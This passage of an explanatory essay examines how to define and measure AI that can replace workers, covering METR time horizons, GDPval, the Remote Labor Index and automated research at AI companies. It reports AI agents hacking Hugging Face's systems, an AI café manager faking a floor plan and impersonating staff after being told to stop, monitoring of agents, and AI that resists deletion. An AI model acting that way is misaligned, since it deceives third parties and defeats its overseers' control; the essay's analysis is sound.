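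A commenter on Ngo's post objected that the content of a task matters more than its length. Summarising a 10,000-page book might take a person a month, but AI might soon do it. Working out the design of a new type of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, also took the commenter a month or two. He spent that time building concepts that existed nowhere on the internet, and afterwards he could answer questions about the device in a second. He thought language models would never do this without new algorithmic breakthroughs.

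Ngo replied that the month of research should count as the task, not the one-second answer it produced. He agreed that AI would not master all month-long tasks at once, but he expected less time between them than the commenter did. The lidar example still weakens the link between length and difficulty. It also involves the ability to accumulate experience, which GPT-5 lacked in the ten-domain test.

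Another commenter pointed out that becoming a surgeon or learning higher mathematics from scratch takes people more than a year. An AI that could practice every existing profession but couldn't learn new ones would leave work for people whenever a new profession appeared. It might count as Greater AGI at release but not later, as the range of cognitive work grew.

### How METR measures time horizons

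METR has put a similar idea into practice for a narrower range of work. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. A model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

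When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, it estimated that the horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023 (METR, 2026). In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the model's horizon as "at least" 16 hours.

Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview "could work for" that long, a natural reading of "time horizon" that METR explicitly rejects. A time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long a person would need to complete it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a 16-hour task in a few hours. A long run also doesn't show that an agent can do difficult tasks, since it might run for a week and accomplish nothing.

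A model that succeeds half the time is also far from able to work unsupervised. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's 50% horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's older set of tasks. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. METR expects horizons at different success rates to grow at similar speeds. If both doubled every 131 days, the 80% horizon would take about 15 months to reach 4 hours 49 minutes.

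An employer who wanted to do without human checkers would need a success rate above 80%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. A logistic curve drawn through Opus 4.5's 50% and 80% horizons, with task length on a logarithmic scale, reaches 99% at tasks that take a person about seven seconds. This is a rough illustration rather than a measurement, because it extends the curve far beyond those two points, but it suggests that a 50% horizon of several hours is little evidence of reliable work.

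A system that succeeds half the time overall may be much more reliable on some tasks than on others. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a July 2026 episode of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Wiblin points out that the system can complete the tasks with mixed results by making more attempts, provided that someone or something can recognise a success. The tasks at which it always fails still need a person.

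### Tidy tests and messy work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, with complete instructions and a clear criterion of success that a computer can check. Most paid work involves other people, and its results often can't be scored automatically. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance fell substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

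The human times also come from people who have never seen the project before, whom METR compares to a new employee or a freelancer. The worker an employer would think of replacing already knows the software, and Wiblin thinks such a person might finish some of the tasks in a tenth of the time. At that rate, a task rated at 16 hours would take them less than two.

Wiblin argues that AI is much better at tidy tasks than at messy ones because of the way companies train it. If a computer can check an answer, a model can make thousands of attempts and learn from those that succeed. Programming and mathematics provide this kind of feedback, but running a business doesn't. The effects of a business decision may take months to appear, and even then the owner may not know whether it was right.

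He compares several tests, beginning with OpenAI's GDPval, which consists of well-specified computer tasks from 44 professions. When GDPval appeared in September 2025, the best models beat human professionals about 40% of the time. By July 2026, graders preferred the human's answer over the one from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 less than 5% of the time. People graded the original answers and AI graded the later ones, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Each task was also only part of a job.

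Results are worse when the system has to decide what to do next. In Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine. Models' final balances rose from about $1,000 to about $10,000 in a year, but the test's creators think a good human player would make more than $60,000. Wiblin doesn't give this result much weight, because the best strategy in the simulation is peculiar and some recent models earned less because their training had made them more honest in business. On AA-Briefcase, which simulates a month of office work with thousands of disorganised files, Fable completed every part of a task only about 3% of the time.

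The most realistic trials are two small businesses that Andon Labs, a company that tests AI, set up with AI managers. One is a café in Stockholm managed by "Mona". Mona hired two baristas, arranged electricity and broadband, and applied to the police for outdoor seating, but made up the floor plan for that application. It also ordered 120 eggs for a café that had no way to cook them, and sometimes missed the deadline for ordering food, which left the baristas with nothing to sell. The café took in $10,378, but its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months.

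The other business, a shop in San Francisco, went from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months. Its AI manager, "Luna", handled most daily operations fairly well but hardly considered long-term strategy. Neither set of accounts proves much, because new cafés often fail under human owners and rents in San Francisco are very high. The managers' specific mistakes are more informative, because a competent person without special knowledge of the trade would have avoided most of them.

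These businesses also show that people may put an AI system in charge before it can do the job well, as Andon Labs did when it gave Mona a café to run. Counting the AI systems that run businesses alone would therefore be a poor way to measure how many can do so well.

Wiblin describes progress on messy work as a move from "catastrophic failure to mere failure". He thinks it is unknown whether the gap between tidy and messy work is closing, because there is no common unit for comparing them. He recorded the episode before OpenAI released Astra, whose success in unfamiliar games might be a sign that it copes better with unclear instructions, although games, unlike a café, have fixed rules and a definite end.

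### The cost of checking

How much time a law firm saves with an assistant that needs checking depends on three numbers. Suppose that a task takes a person *H* hours, and that an AI tries it first and succeeds with probability *p*. A person then spends *c* hours checking the result. If it is wrong, she does the whole task herself. On average, she spends

*c* + (1 − *p*)*H* hours.

If an AI has an 80% chance of completing a task that would take a worker eight hours, and she needs one hour to check the result and redoes the task herself when the AI fails, she spends an average of 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.6 hours per task. This saves about two-thirds of her time, but her employer still needs her to check the results and redo the failed tasks.

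The effect of *c* falling to zero depends on why it falls. If an automatic test catches every mistake without taking any human time, the average human time drops to 1.6 hours and every finished task is correct. If the employer merely stops checking, nobody knows which tasks to redo, so the human time drops to zero and 20 out of every 100 results go to customers with mistakes.

It can still make sense to stop checking if mistakes do little harm. Let *L* be the total harm from an undetected mistake, measured in hours of work. Checking is worthwhile only if *L* is greater than *H* + *c*/(1 − *p*).

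| AI's success rate | Average human time with checking | Checking pays if a missed mistake costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.6 hours | 13 hours |
| 95% | 1.4 hours | 28 hours |
| 99% | 1.08 hours | 108 hours |
| 99.9% | 1.008 hours | 1,008 hours |

An 80% success rate may be good enough to let a system write product descriptions unsupervised, because a bad description does little harm. A mistake in a drug dose or a merger contract can do far more harm than losing 1,008 hours, so the employer would still want someone to check the work even at 99.9%. The same system can therefore be independent in one job and not in another, even if it is right equally often in both.

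The table also shows why progress towards Greater AGI may look slow even while models improve. Going from 80% to 99% saves an hour and a half per task, but going from 99% to 99.9% saves only about four minutes, because nearly all the remaining time is spent on the check. With a one-hour check on an eight-hour task, even a perfect AI would let a person do only eight times as much work as before, so the big saving comes when someone is confident enough to stop checking.

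Anthropic seems to have reached this limit. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the bottleneck as Claude produced more code. The company calls this an example of Amdahl's law, the principle that when one part of a process speeds up, the slowest remaining part limits the overall pace. Anthropic could hire more reviewers, make review easier, or let AI do more of it. Only the last option would reduce the company's dependence on people, provided the AI reviewer caught mistakes that the AI programmer had missed.

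Reliability is hardest to achieve in long projects. If a project has 20 steps and the system gets each one right 98% of the time, all 20 will succeed only about 67% of the time (0.98<sup>20</sup>). For the whole project to succeed 99% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.95% of the time. These figures assume that errors are independent and that any one of them ruins the project. Real agents notice and fix some of their mistakes, so the calculation applies best to the ones they miss.

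The same arithmetic can make progress look sudden. In a 100-step project, reducing the error rate from 2% to 1% per step raises the chance of success from 13% to 37%. Wiblin gives this kind of explanation for why programmers who had dismissed coding agents began to rely on them in late 2025. The chance of an error at each step had fallen until handing over a well-specified task was faster than doing it themselves. As far as he could tell, no new type of learning had appeared.

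### AI research at OpenAI and Anthropic

The best available evidence from real work comes from companies that use AI to develop AI. Their figures probably overstate what an ordinary office would achieve, because the companies have an interest in impressive results and their staff are unusually good at using the tools.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, by its own measurements, the company had met its goal of building an automated "research intern" by September. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Because the definition includes human direction, the claim concerns the kind of help expected of Lesser AGI, and only in one field. People still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

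By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labour. But in the previous six months, over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. If agents succeeded at 80% of the tasks of this length that they attempted, they would have completed less than 40% without human intervention.

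OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether tasks had succeeded, and left out those with uncertain outcomes. Tasks with clear outcomes are likely to be better defined than the rest, which would inflate the success rates. The intervention figure can overstate how much help the AI needed, because it counts a ten-second clarification the same as an intervention that saved the task. People also sometimes intervene when the work would have succeeded without them.

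Anthropic grades its own research on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no human is involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

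In August 2026 Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. At AL5, an AI would identify a problem, decide what work it called for, develop and test a solution, and put it into use with no human involvement. Humans supervised even the work that Claude led, which the headline of Ghaffary's Bloomberg report on the result, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, does not mention.

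Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. This is an obvious weakness in the method, because both stages could share the same error if Claude tends to overestimate its own part in the work. The rise from less than 1% to 26% is more convincing than either figure alone if any such bias stayed constant.

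METR's (2026) outside review of Anthropic's earlier evidence gives another reason for caution. It examined the research section of the company's February risk report, which relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its small sample and the coarseness and framing of its questions. In earlier research, METR had also found it difficult to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. The new index avoids some of these problems by using work records, but it relies on a model's judgement instead of staff opinions.

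METR also criticised the risk report for overlooking how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. This is a reason to take Lesser AGI seriously even where people remain in charge, because a laboratory might make progress much faster even if its researchers only choose directions and check results.

Choosing directions may be the hardest part to hand over to AI. When Anthropic looked at cases in which its researchers believed they had taken a wrong turn, Mythos proposed a better direction 64% of the time. When the researchers thought they had chosen well, it did so only 20% of the time. Wiblin notes that it is easy to beat people on decisions they already consider mistakes, and that AI judged which direction was better. If those judgments were right, Mythos sometimes improved even on decisions the researchers thought were good, but this doesn't show that it could have chosen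 what to investigate in the first place. At OpenAI, high-level planning makes up only a minimal fraction of the text that agents produce.

### When people supervise for safety

These measures record how companies use AI, so they reflect both what AI can do and what companies allow it to do. If Anthropic told its supervisors to stop intervening, more of its work might immediately move from AL4 to AL5 without any change in Claude. Anthropic's figures could also fall if AI companies agreed to slow down and kept people more closely involved.

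A model can be given less freedom without becoming less capable, as happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. After its agents hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and tightened its controls. On 7 August it added restrictions for Astra because early tests suggested that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. The computing that researchers used for experiments with Astra-class models fell by a further 59% in the following week.

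Much of the supervision no longer involves people directly. In August, Anthropic's most-used internal platform had about 30,000 agents running at a time. An automatic monitor checked every action before an agent carried it out and blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, and people looked at about 50 of them. The monitors look for dangerous behaviour, so a low rate of blocked actions is little evidence of the quality of the research.

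The presence of a supervisor is weak evidence that a system needs one. The changes she makes are more informative. If she corrects 200 of every 1,000 results, the system depends on her. If she approves all 1,000, she may be there only as a precaution, or she may have stopped reading carefully. An employer could find out by planting deliberate mistakes among the results and seeing whether she catches them.

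However, safety and ability overlap. An employee who broke into another company's computers to finish an assignment would be unfit to work unsupervised, even if the assignment was done well. Morris and colleagues' highest level of autonomy likewise requires a system to behave acceptably without continuous oversight. Mona failed in a smaller way when it impersonated an Andon Labs employee to apply for an alcohol licence, then tried again under another employee's name after being told to stop. When a system has done such things, supervision makes up for something it lacks. But if people supervise it only because nobody has yet ruled out such behaviour, the system may already be able to work alone.

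## When a system can replace a worker

A system that needs no supervision may still be unable to replace anyone, because most workers do many different tasks and it may do only some of them. Whether it can take over a job depends on which tasks it can't do.

### Tasks, jobs and occupations

A task is a single piece of work with a result, such as reconciling a bank statement. A job is the set of tasks an employer gives one person, so AI could take over a task everywhere it occurs without eliminating any jobs. An occupation consists of all the jobs of one kind, such as bookkeeping, and "all labour" means every occupation.

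Suppose a letting agency employs ten property managers, who each work 40 hours a week. It buys an AI system that can do 90% of their tasks, including drafting leases, chasing late rent and scheduling repairs. The managers still have to calm angry tenants and decide which builders to trust. If every task takes the same time, each manager has four hours of work left a week, so one person could do the remaining work of all ten. The agency might dismiss the other nine, or its lower prices might attract ten times as many landlords and it would need all ten managers again. Either way, it needs at least one manager, so the system can't take over the whole job.

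The 90% figure also doesn't account for how long the remaining tasks take. If they are slow, they could fill half of each manager's week, and the agency would need five managers rather than one.

Mass job losses are possible without any machine that can do a whole job alone. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) describes a shop that replaces four cashiers with four checkout kiosks and one employee to oversee them. The kiosks cut the number of jobs by three-quarters, but they still depend on the remaining employee. An entire occupation can disappear in the same way. Mechanised looms put many thousands of hand-weavers out of work in the early nineteenth century, but the mills still needed people to run the looms.

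Tawil points out that studies that count tasks give only an upper limit on how much work AI could take over. One well-known study found that GPT-4, together with software people were likely to build around it, could speed up more than half the tasks of over 46% of workers. When AI speeds up a task, a person usually still does it.

The order in which AI masters tasks also affects when jobs become replaceable. If it mastered every task in one occupation before starting on the next, occupations would become replaceable one at a time. If it improved at all tasks together, it might do 80% of the tasks in every job while almost no job was replaceable, and then many jobs might become replaceable quickly. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026) reports evidence for the broad, gradual pattern. It collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering over 6,000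 tasks, and found few abrupt jumps in narrow groups of tasks. That would fit a long period of Lesser AGI followed by a fairly quick transition to Greater AGI. But the sample contains only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt, which leaves out many of the tasks most likely to keep people in their jobs.

### The drop-in remote worker

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularised the phrase "drop-in remote worker" in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness*. He imagined an AI agent that joins a company like a new colleague, uses the same chat and office software as everyone else, and can spend weeks on a project by itself. He thought companies could adopt it more easily than weaker AI because they could give it an existing job instead of redesigning their procedures around it.

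A system can count as able to replace a worker even if it needs a good deal of help at the start. Like a new employee, it may need accounts, documents, introductions and someone to explain how the firm does things. It may also depend on software that engineers wrote for it, just as an accountant uses a spreadsheet program she didn't write.

An AI can need ordinary management and still count as a drop-in worker. Someone can assign its work, answer its questions and look over its results about as often as she would with a human contractor. It doesn't count if it needs help that no contractor would need. Suppose a new hire takes up 20 hours of her colleagues' time in her first month and two hours a month after that. An AI that takes up 20 hours in its first month may be a drop-in worker, but one that takes up 20 hours every month is not, because a colleague is doing part of its job.

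The phrase doesn't specify how many jobs the AI must be able to fill. A company might sell a drop-in customer service agent years before anyone could sell a drop-in lawyer. One forecaster might require a tenth of remote jobs and another half, while Greater AGI requires virtually all of them.

### Replacement before human-level learning

Miessler expects soft AGI, which only emulates human learning, to arrive before hard AGI, so AI would replace workers before it becomes as general as a human. People usually expect the opposite order, with replacement as a consequence of generality. Miessler predicts that at least one soft AGI, equivalent to what others call a drop-in remote worker, will be on sale in 2026 or 2027. It would attend the new-employee orientation, take instructions from a manager, work with the team and deliver results, 160 hours a week for a fraction of a salary.

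His argument is about incentives. Employers don't care whether a system really learns or only appears to, as long as the work gets done. He puts the world's annual pay for knowledge workers at $50 trillion, which looks much too high, since it is nearly half of the world's annual economic output. But the incentive would be enormous even at a fifth of that.

The reversal comes partly from where Miessler sets his two standards. Hard AGI has to match the best human at most tasks. No employer asks that of an ordinary accountant, so a system good enough to replace one would naturally come first. The order would be much less clear if hard AGI only had to learn as well as a typical employee. Most of what he expects of a soft AGI requires remembering things, such as what the manager said last week and how the team likes its reports, so the order would then depend on whether a workaround such as written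 notes is enough for a year in a job.

His prediction also depends on how many knowledge workers the product must be able to replace. A product that could replace only call-centre staff might well appear by 2027, but it would fall far short of Greater AGI. The incentive shows that companies will try to go further, but it doesn't help much in predicting when they will succeed.

### Taking the people away

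We can test whether workers are still necessary by asking how far output would fall without them. A post in Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter that Ajeya Cotra edits, bases several milestones on this question. It starts with farming, where machines do an enormous amount of the work. Harvests would probably shrink by well over 90% if farmers lost all their machines, but they would fall by 100% if nobody could do any farm work, because the tractors would stand idle.

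A sector reaches "adequacy" when AIs could keep producing something without any humans, even if the output might be small and poor. It reaches "parity" when removing the AIs would reduce output by more than removing the humans would. It reaches "supremacy" when removing the humans would increase output, as it already would in chess, where people who overrule the computer's moves make its play worse.

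The newsletter puts "full automation" between parity and supremacy. For AI research, it defines this milestone as the point when the leading AI company could fire its entire technical staff and slow its rate of progress on relevant benchmarks by less than 25%. It calls the 25% threshold fairly arbitrary.

Suppose a research laboratory produces 100 units of output a year with both humans and AIs, 40 with humans alone and 55 with AIs alone. Removing the humans would reduce its output by 45%, and removing the AIs would reduce it by 60%. The laboratory has reached parity because losing the AIs would reduce output more than losing the humans, but it has not reached full automation because 45% is above the 25% limit. If the AIs alone could produce 80 units, removing the humans would reduce output by only 20%, and the laboratory would have reached full automation. In the table, the other two figures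 stay at 100 and 40.

| Output of AIs alone | Change in output if the humans leave | Highest milestone reached |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −100% | None |
| 10 | −90% | Adequacy |
| 55 | −45% | Parity |
| 80 | −20% | Full automation |
| 105 | +5% | Supremacy |

The losses of 45% and 60% add up to more than 100% because humans and AIs make each other more productive. For the same reason, full automation can get further away even as AI improves. If better AIs raised the laboratory's combined output to 200 but still produced only 80 alone, removing the humans would reduce output by 60%. People would have become more valuable because they had better AIs to work with.

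The result also depends on how long the test lasts. If every researcher left on a Friday, the agents would still be running on Monday and might finish the experiments already under way. The newsletter says that today's agents would probably get "catastrophically stuck" within weeks, but that they might still be adequate, since tens of thousands of them might eventually make a little progress by writing terrible code for years. An outsider would have trouble finding out, because no company would hand over its research to barely adequate AIs.

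A company could run a small version of the test by sending a team on leave for a month, letting its AI agents carry on, and comparing their output with that of an ordinary month. This would be more informative than the share of work AI does today. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, but the company's progress might have fallen by 10% or 100% if the staff had left.

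The newsletter's best guess is that AI research will reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity about two years after that, and supremacy within another year. It expects the last step to be quick because millions of AI researchers, rather than thousands of human ones, would be working on better AI. These are one writer's estimates, and the forecast for the last step assumes that limited computing power and slow experiments would not hold the extra researchers back. The newsletter also warns that, for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition alone can double or triple the median time they forecast.

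Greater AGI is stricter than the 25% test in two respects. First, it allows no loss of output, whereas a laboratory can pass the 25% test and still depend on a few of its staff. For example, if firing 2,000 researchers reduced its progress by 20%, the whole loss might come from 30 of them. Second, Greater AGI must meet this standard in virtually every kind of cognitive work, not only in AI research, though the newsletter predicts that AI research will set the pace for other sectors.

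### GDPval

Nobody has run a removal test on an entire occupation, so the nearest evidence comes from giving AI the same work as professionals. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) does this for separate tasks. It covers 44 mainly digital occupations, chosen because they pay the most in total wages within nine sectors that each account for more than 5% of American output. Workers in these occupations earn a total of $3 trillion a year.

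Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks modelled on their own work. Each task consists of a request, usually with some files, and a finished product. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a price quotation, and in another, a private investigator's supervisor has to compile a report on an insurance claim. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average. Other experts in the same occupation compare the AI's product with a human's without being told which is which. Each comparison usually takes more than an hour.

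Claude Opus 4.1 did best at the launch in 2025. On a public subset of 220 tasks, the judges rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. Tawil reports that GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, reached 83%.

A score of 83% is based on which products experts preferred, not on how much of the work was correct. Two experts who judged the same pair of products agreed only 71% of the time, so the scores partly reflect taste. The comparisons also don't record why a product lost. The AI's quotation might lose because its layout is ugly or because it offers the equipment at a tenth of its price, and the pricing error would matter much more to an employer.

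AI has graded most of the later results. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* gives that model 1,861 points on GDPval-AA v2, a version run by the company Artificial Analysis, which is over 100 points more than Claude Fable 5. The points are Elo ratings, as in chess, and on the usual scale a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of direct comparisons. This shows that models are still improving at such tasks, but not that they outperform human professionals.

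GDPval leaves out much of what makes up a job. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded physical work and tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, proprietary software or communication with other people. Each request contains everything the model needs to know, whereas an employee often has to find out what the client wants. When the researchers gave a model less context, it did worse. The model also gets only one attempt and can't ask questions or respond to feedback.

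The chosen occupations can also include work that isn't digital, because an occupation counted as digital if at least 60% of its tasks were, weighted by importance and frequency. A system could therefore do every digital task in one of these occupations and leave as much as 40% of the work undone.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index tests whole projects instead of tasks. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, bought samples of past work from freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for remote projects, and added some from elsewhere. They checked 550 of the freelancers' projects for missing files and unclear instructions, and ended up with 240. A typical project might be designing a ring, animating an advertisement or drawing up a floor plan. The projects took 28.9 hours and cost $633 on average, but half cost $200 or less.

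The AI receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Three people compare its result with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that judges agree with each other on 94.4% of these decisions, far more often than GDPval's experts do. This is probably because obvious failures, such as a video missing its second half, are easier to agree on than a choice between two decent reports.

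| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the work | Tasks that professionals wrote | Projects that freelancers had completed |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| The AI succeeds if | Experts rate its work equal or better | A reasonable client would accept it as equal or better |
| Best score at launch in 2025 | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| Later score from human judges | 83% (GPT-5.4) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |

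When the index appeared, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects. Scale Labs attributes almost half the failures to amateurish quality and over a third to incomplete work, with some projects failing for both reasons. In a failed project, a house might change shape from one drawing to the next. The successes were mostly in audio editing, simple images, report writing and finding data.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the newest results. Fable 5 completed 15.8% of the projects, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% and GPT-5.5 completed 6.3%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5.

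Some of the increase since 2025 comes from giving agents more time and better tools. Agents in the first trials had an hour and a budget of $30 for each project. Later agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised their work until it found the work acceptable or the budget ran out. But *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the evaluators had already lengthened the time limit and installed more software when Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 4%. Fable 5 also scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8 in the same round of tests, although Fable 5 had a larger budget. Better models therefore probably account for much of the increase.

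To replace people, Greater AGI must be cheap enough as well as good enough. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project. If it spent that much on every attempt and succeeded at 15.8% of them, each accepted project would cost about $950, roughly 50% more than the freelancers' average price. The true cost is lower because many attempts don't use the whole budget, and a sensible client would give the AI only the kinds of project it does well. However, the index's own measure overstates savings. When an AI fails, the measure includes the price of the freelancer who does the project instead, but leaves out what the client spent on the failed attempt and on discovering the failure.

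It can be difficult to tell whether a system can replace a worker. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing human judges with an AI judge, which accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted only 6.25%. The AI judge also overrated Opus 4.8 by a factor of more than two. This is a reason to be cautious about GDPval's AI-graded results too, although an AI can inspect a written report more easily than a 3D model.

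Models' success rates stayed level or rose slightly on projects that took freelancers longer, so METR's approach of measuring ability by the length of a task doesn't work here. The models still could not do some jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music, but they finished some programming and digital art projects in minutes that would have taken a person hours.

### What a perfect score would mean

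The gap between 83% and 15.8% is partly due to the type of work tested. The Remote Labor Index consists largely of images, video, sound and 3D models, because its organisers needed projects that people could judge by looking or listening. AI is generally worse at these than at text. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing. The index would therefore understate how useful AI is to an office that needs reports, and GDPval would overstate its usefulness to an animation studio.

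Cluttered files also seem to make work harder for AI. Brand and Burnham compare both tests with APEX-Agents, in which an AI does tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law in a file system full of duplicates, abandoned drafts and other clients' documents. The tasks take an expert only about two hours, yet the best model scored 30% in February 2026, when the best GDPval score was 74%. The clutter can't explain the whole gap, because APEX-Agents also has stricter marking and tasks designed to be hard for AI.

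Neither of the main tests covers everything a job involves. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that involve talking to the client, physical labour or results that take months to judge, such as improving a website's position in search engines. A freelancer also has to find clients, discover what they want and respond when they change their minds. Freelance projects are the easiest remote work to hand to a stranger, because the client has already separated them from the rest of the business. An employee has to know about the firm's strategy, its policies and recent events, such as a dispute with a supplier.

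Brand and Burnham conclude that even near-perfect scores wouldn't imply that AI could replace whole jobs. They expect workers to spend less time carrying out tasks and more on planning, delegating and checking, which is a fair description of Lesser AGI. A perfect score on both tests would be good evidence for Lesser AGI. A low score is evidence against Greater AGI, but a high score can't establish it, because neither test includes the work that would remain for people.

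The work also changes while the tests stay the same. A client who wanted a simple logo in 2022 might have hired a freelancer, but today she would probably ask a chatbot first and post the project only if she didn't like the result. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance work was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets. An AI could therefore complete every project on a list from 2022 but hardly any of the projects that clients still pay people to do.

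A definition of Greater AGI needs a date for the jobs it refers to. If it meant the jobs of 2022, AI might qualify while millions of people worked in newer jobs it couldn't do. If it means the jobs that exist at the time of the test, the list keeps changing, but passing the test implies that employers could do without the workers. The second reading fits the purpose of the term better. A forecasting question might still use a fixed list, since it is much easier to check.

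### Work that people want from people

Some customers want a human even when the AI's work is just as good. Tawil lists therapists and judges among the workers likely to keep their jobs for the immediate future, partly because of this preference and partly because laws protect licensed professions. Both jobs consist mostly of listening, reading, talking and writing, so physical skill is not the obstacle to replacing these workers.

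A blind comparison such as GDPval removes this preference by design. Experts might rate an AI's therapy sessions equal to a human therapist's after reading anonymous transcripts. But if half the patients left after learning they had been talking to a machine, the clinic's removal test would show a large loss, and the AI would be unable to replace the therapist despite matching her skill.

Greater AGI has to cover only "virtually all" cognitive work, so it can leave out some jobs that specifically call for a person. If these jobs made up 2% of the total, they would hardly matter. But they might become a large part of the economy if AI did nearly everything else and people spent their money mostly on human teachers, performers and carers. It would then be reasonable to say that AI could do all the work that doesn't specifically call for a person, and to report the rest separately.

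### Whether physical work counts

Greater AGI is limited to cognitive work, but other definitions of AI that can replace workers include physical labour. In a hospital, Greater AGI could replace the staff who schedule appointments, code bills and interpret scans without meeting patients. Nurses and surgeons would have less paperwork, but they would still have to turn patients over and stitch wounds. AI that could also do physical labour could run the hospital with no staff if it had suitable robots.

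Most jobs mix cognitive and physical work, so an AI that took over all cognitive work would change many jobs without eliminating them. An electrician who trained for years to diagnose faults might instead wear a camera while an AI diagnoses them and tells her which cable to replace. This arrangement could last indefinitely under the cognitive-only version of Greater AGI, but under the all-labour version her employer could dismiss her because a robot could do the same job for less.

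The Replacement AI that Hendrycks and colleagues describe would make all human labour "economically obsolete", including physical work. Their definition of AGI leaves out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind, not its sensors and muscles. It also compares a system with one well-educated person, while an economy uses the skills of millions of specialists. A system could therefore match a well-educated adult and still know too little to replace a tunnel engineer or a patent lawyer. They say that Replacement AI could come before or after AGI. It would be strange for it to come first, since AI that did almost every job would seem to need most of the abilities on their list, but it might do those jobs without scoring full marks in every domain, much as people do.

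Hendrycks and colleagues also define "Self-Sustaining AI", which "can autonomously operate indefinitely, acquire resources, and defend its existence". This has little to do with replacing workers. On a loose reading, a program would qualify if it earned money online, rented computers with it and resisted attempts to delete it, even if people still ran the rest of the economy, including the power stations and chip factories. On a strict reading, "indefinitely" means that it must survive even if those people stop working, so it would need its own robots and factories.

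### An AI population without people

Cotra's self-sufficient AI population would meet that strict requirement, since it would have to keep copying itself after every human had died. In a January 2026 post in Planned Obsolescence, she includes in the population the chips, power supply, robots and factories that the AIs depend on.

The AI population would first have to keep itself running. Power lines fail, pumps wear out and roofs leak, so the AIs would have to direct robots to repair the electricity supply and the buildings containing their chips. To grow after that, they could start by making smaller, more efficient versions of themselves, so that more copies could run on the same hardware. Once they ran out of such improvements, they would need more chips. Robots would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers with lithography machines, and build data centres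 and power stations for the finished chips.

Longer-term growth would require new science. The AIs would use up the easiest sources of material and energy and have to find others. They would also have to cope with pollution from their factories and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids.

Supply chains make self-sufficiency a harder milestone than it appears from a list of skills. An economy could function with AI doing 99% of its tasks and people doing the rest, but the AI population would not be self-sufficient if the remaining 1% included replacing a mirror in a lithography machine. Replacement AI has to do only "almost all" tasks, so it might exist without being self-sufficient.

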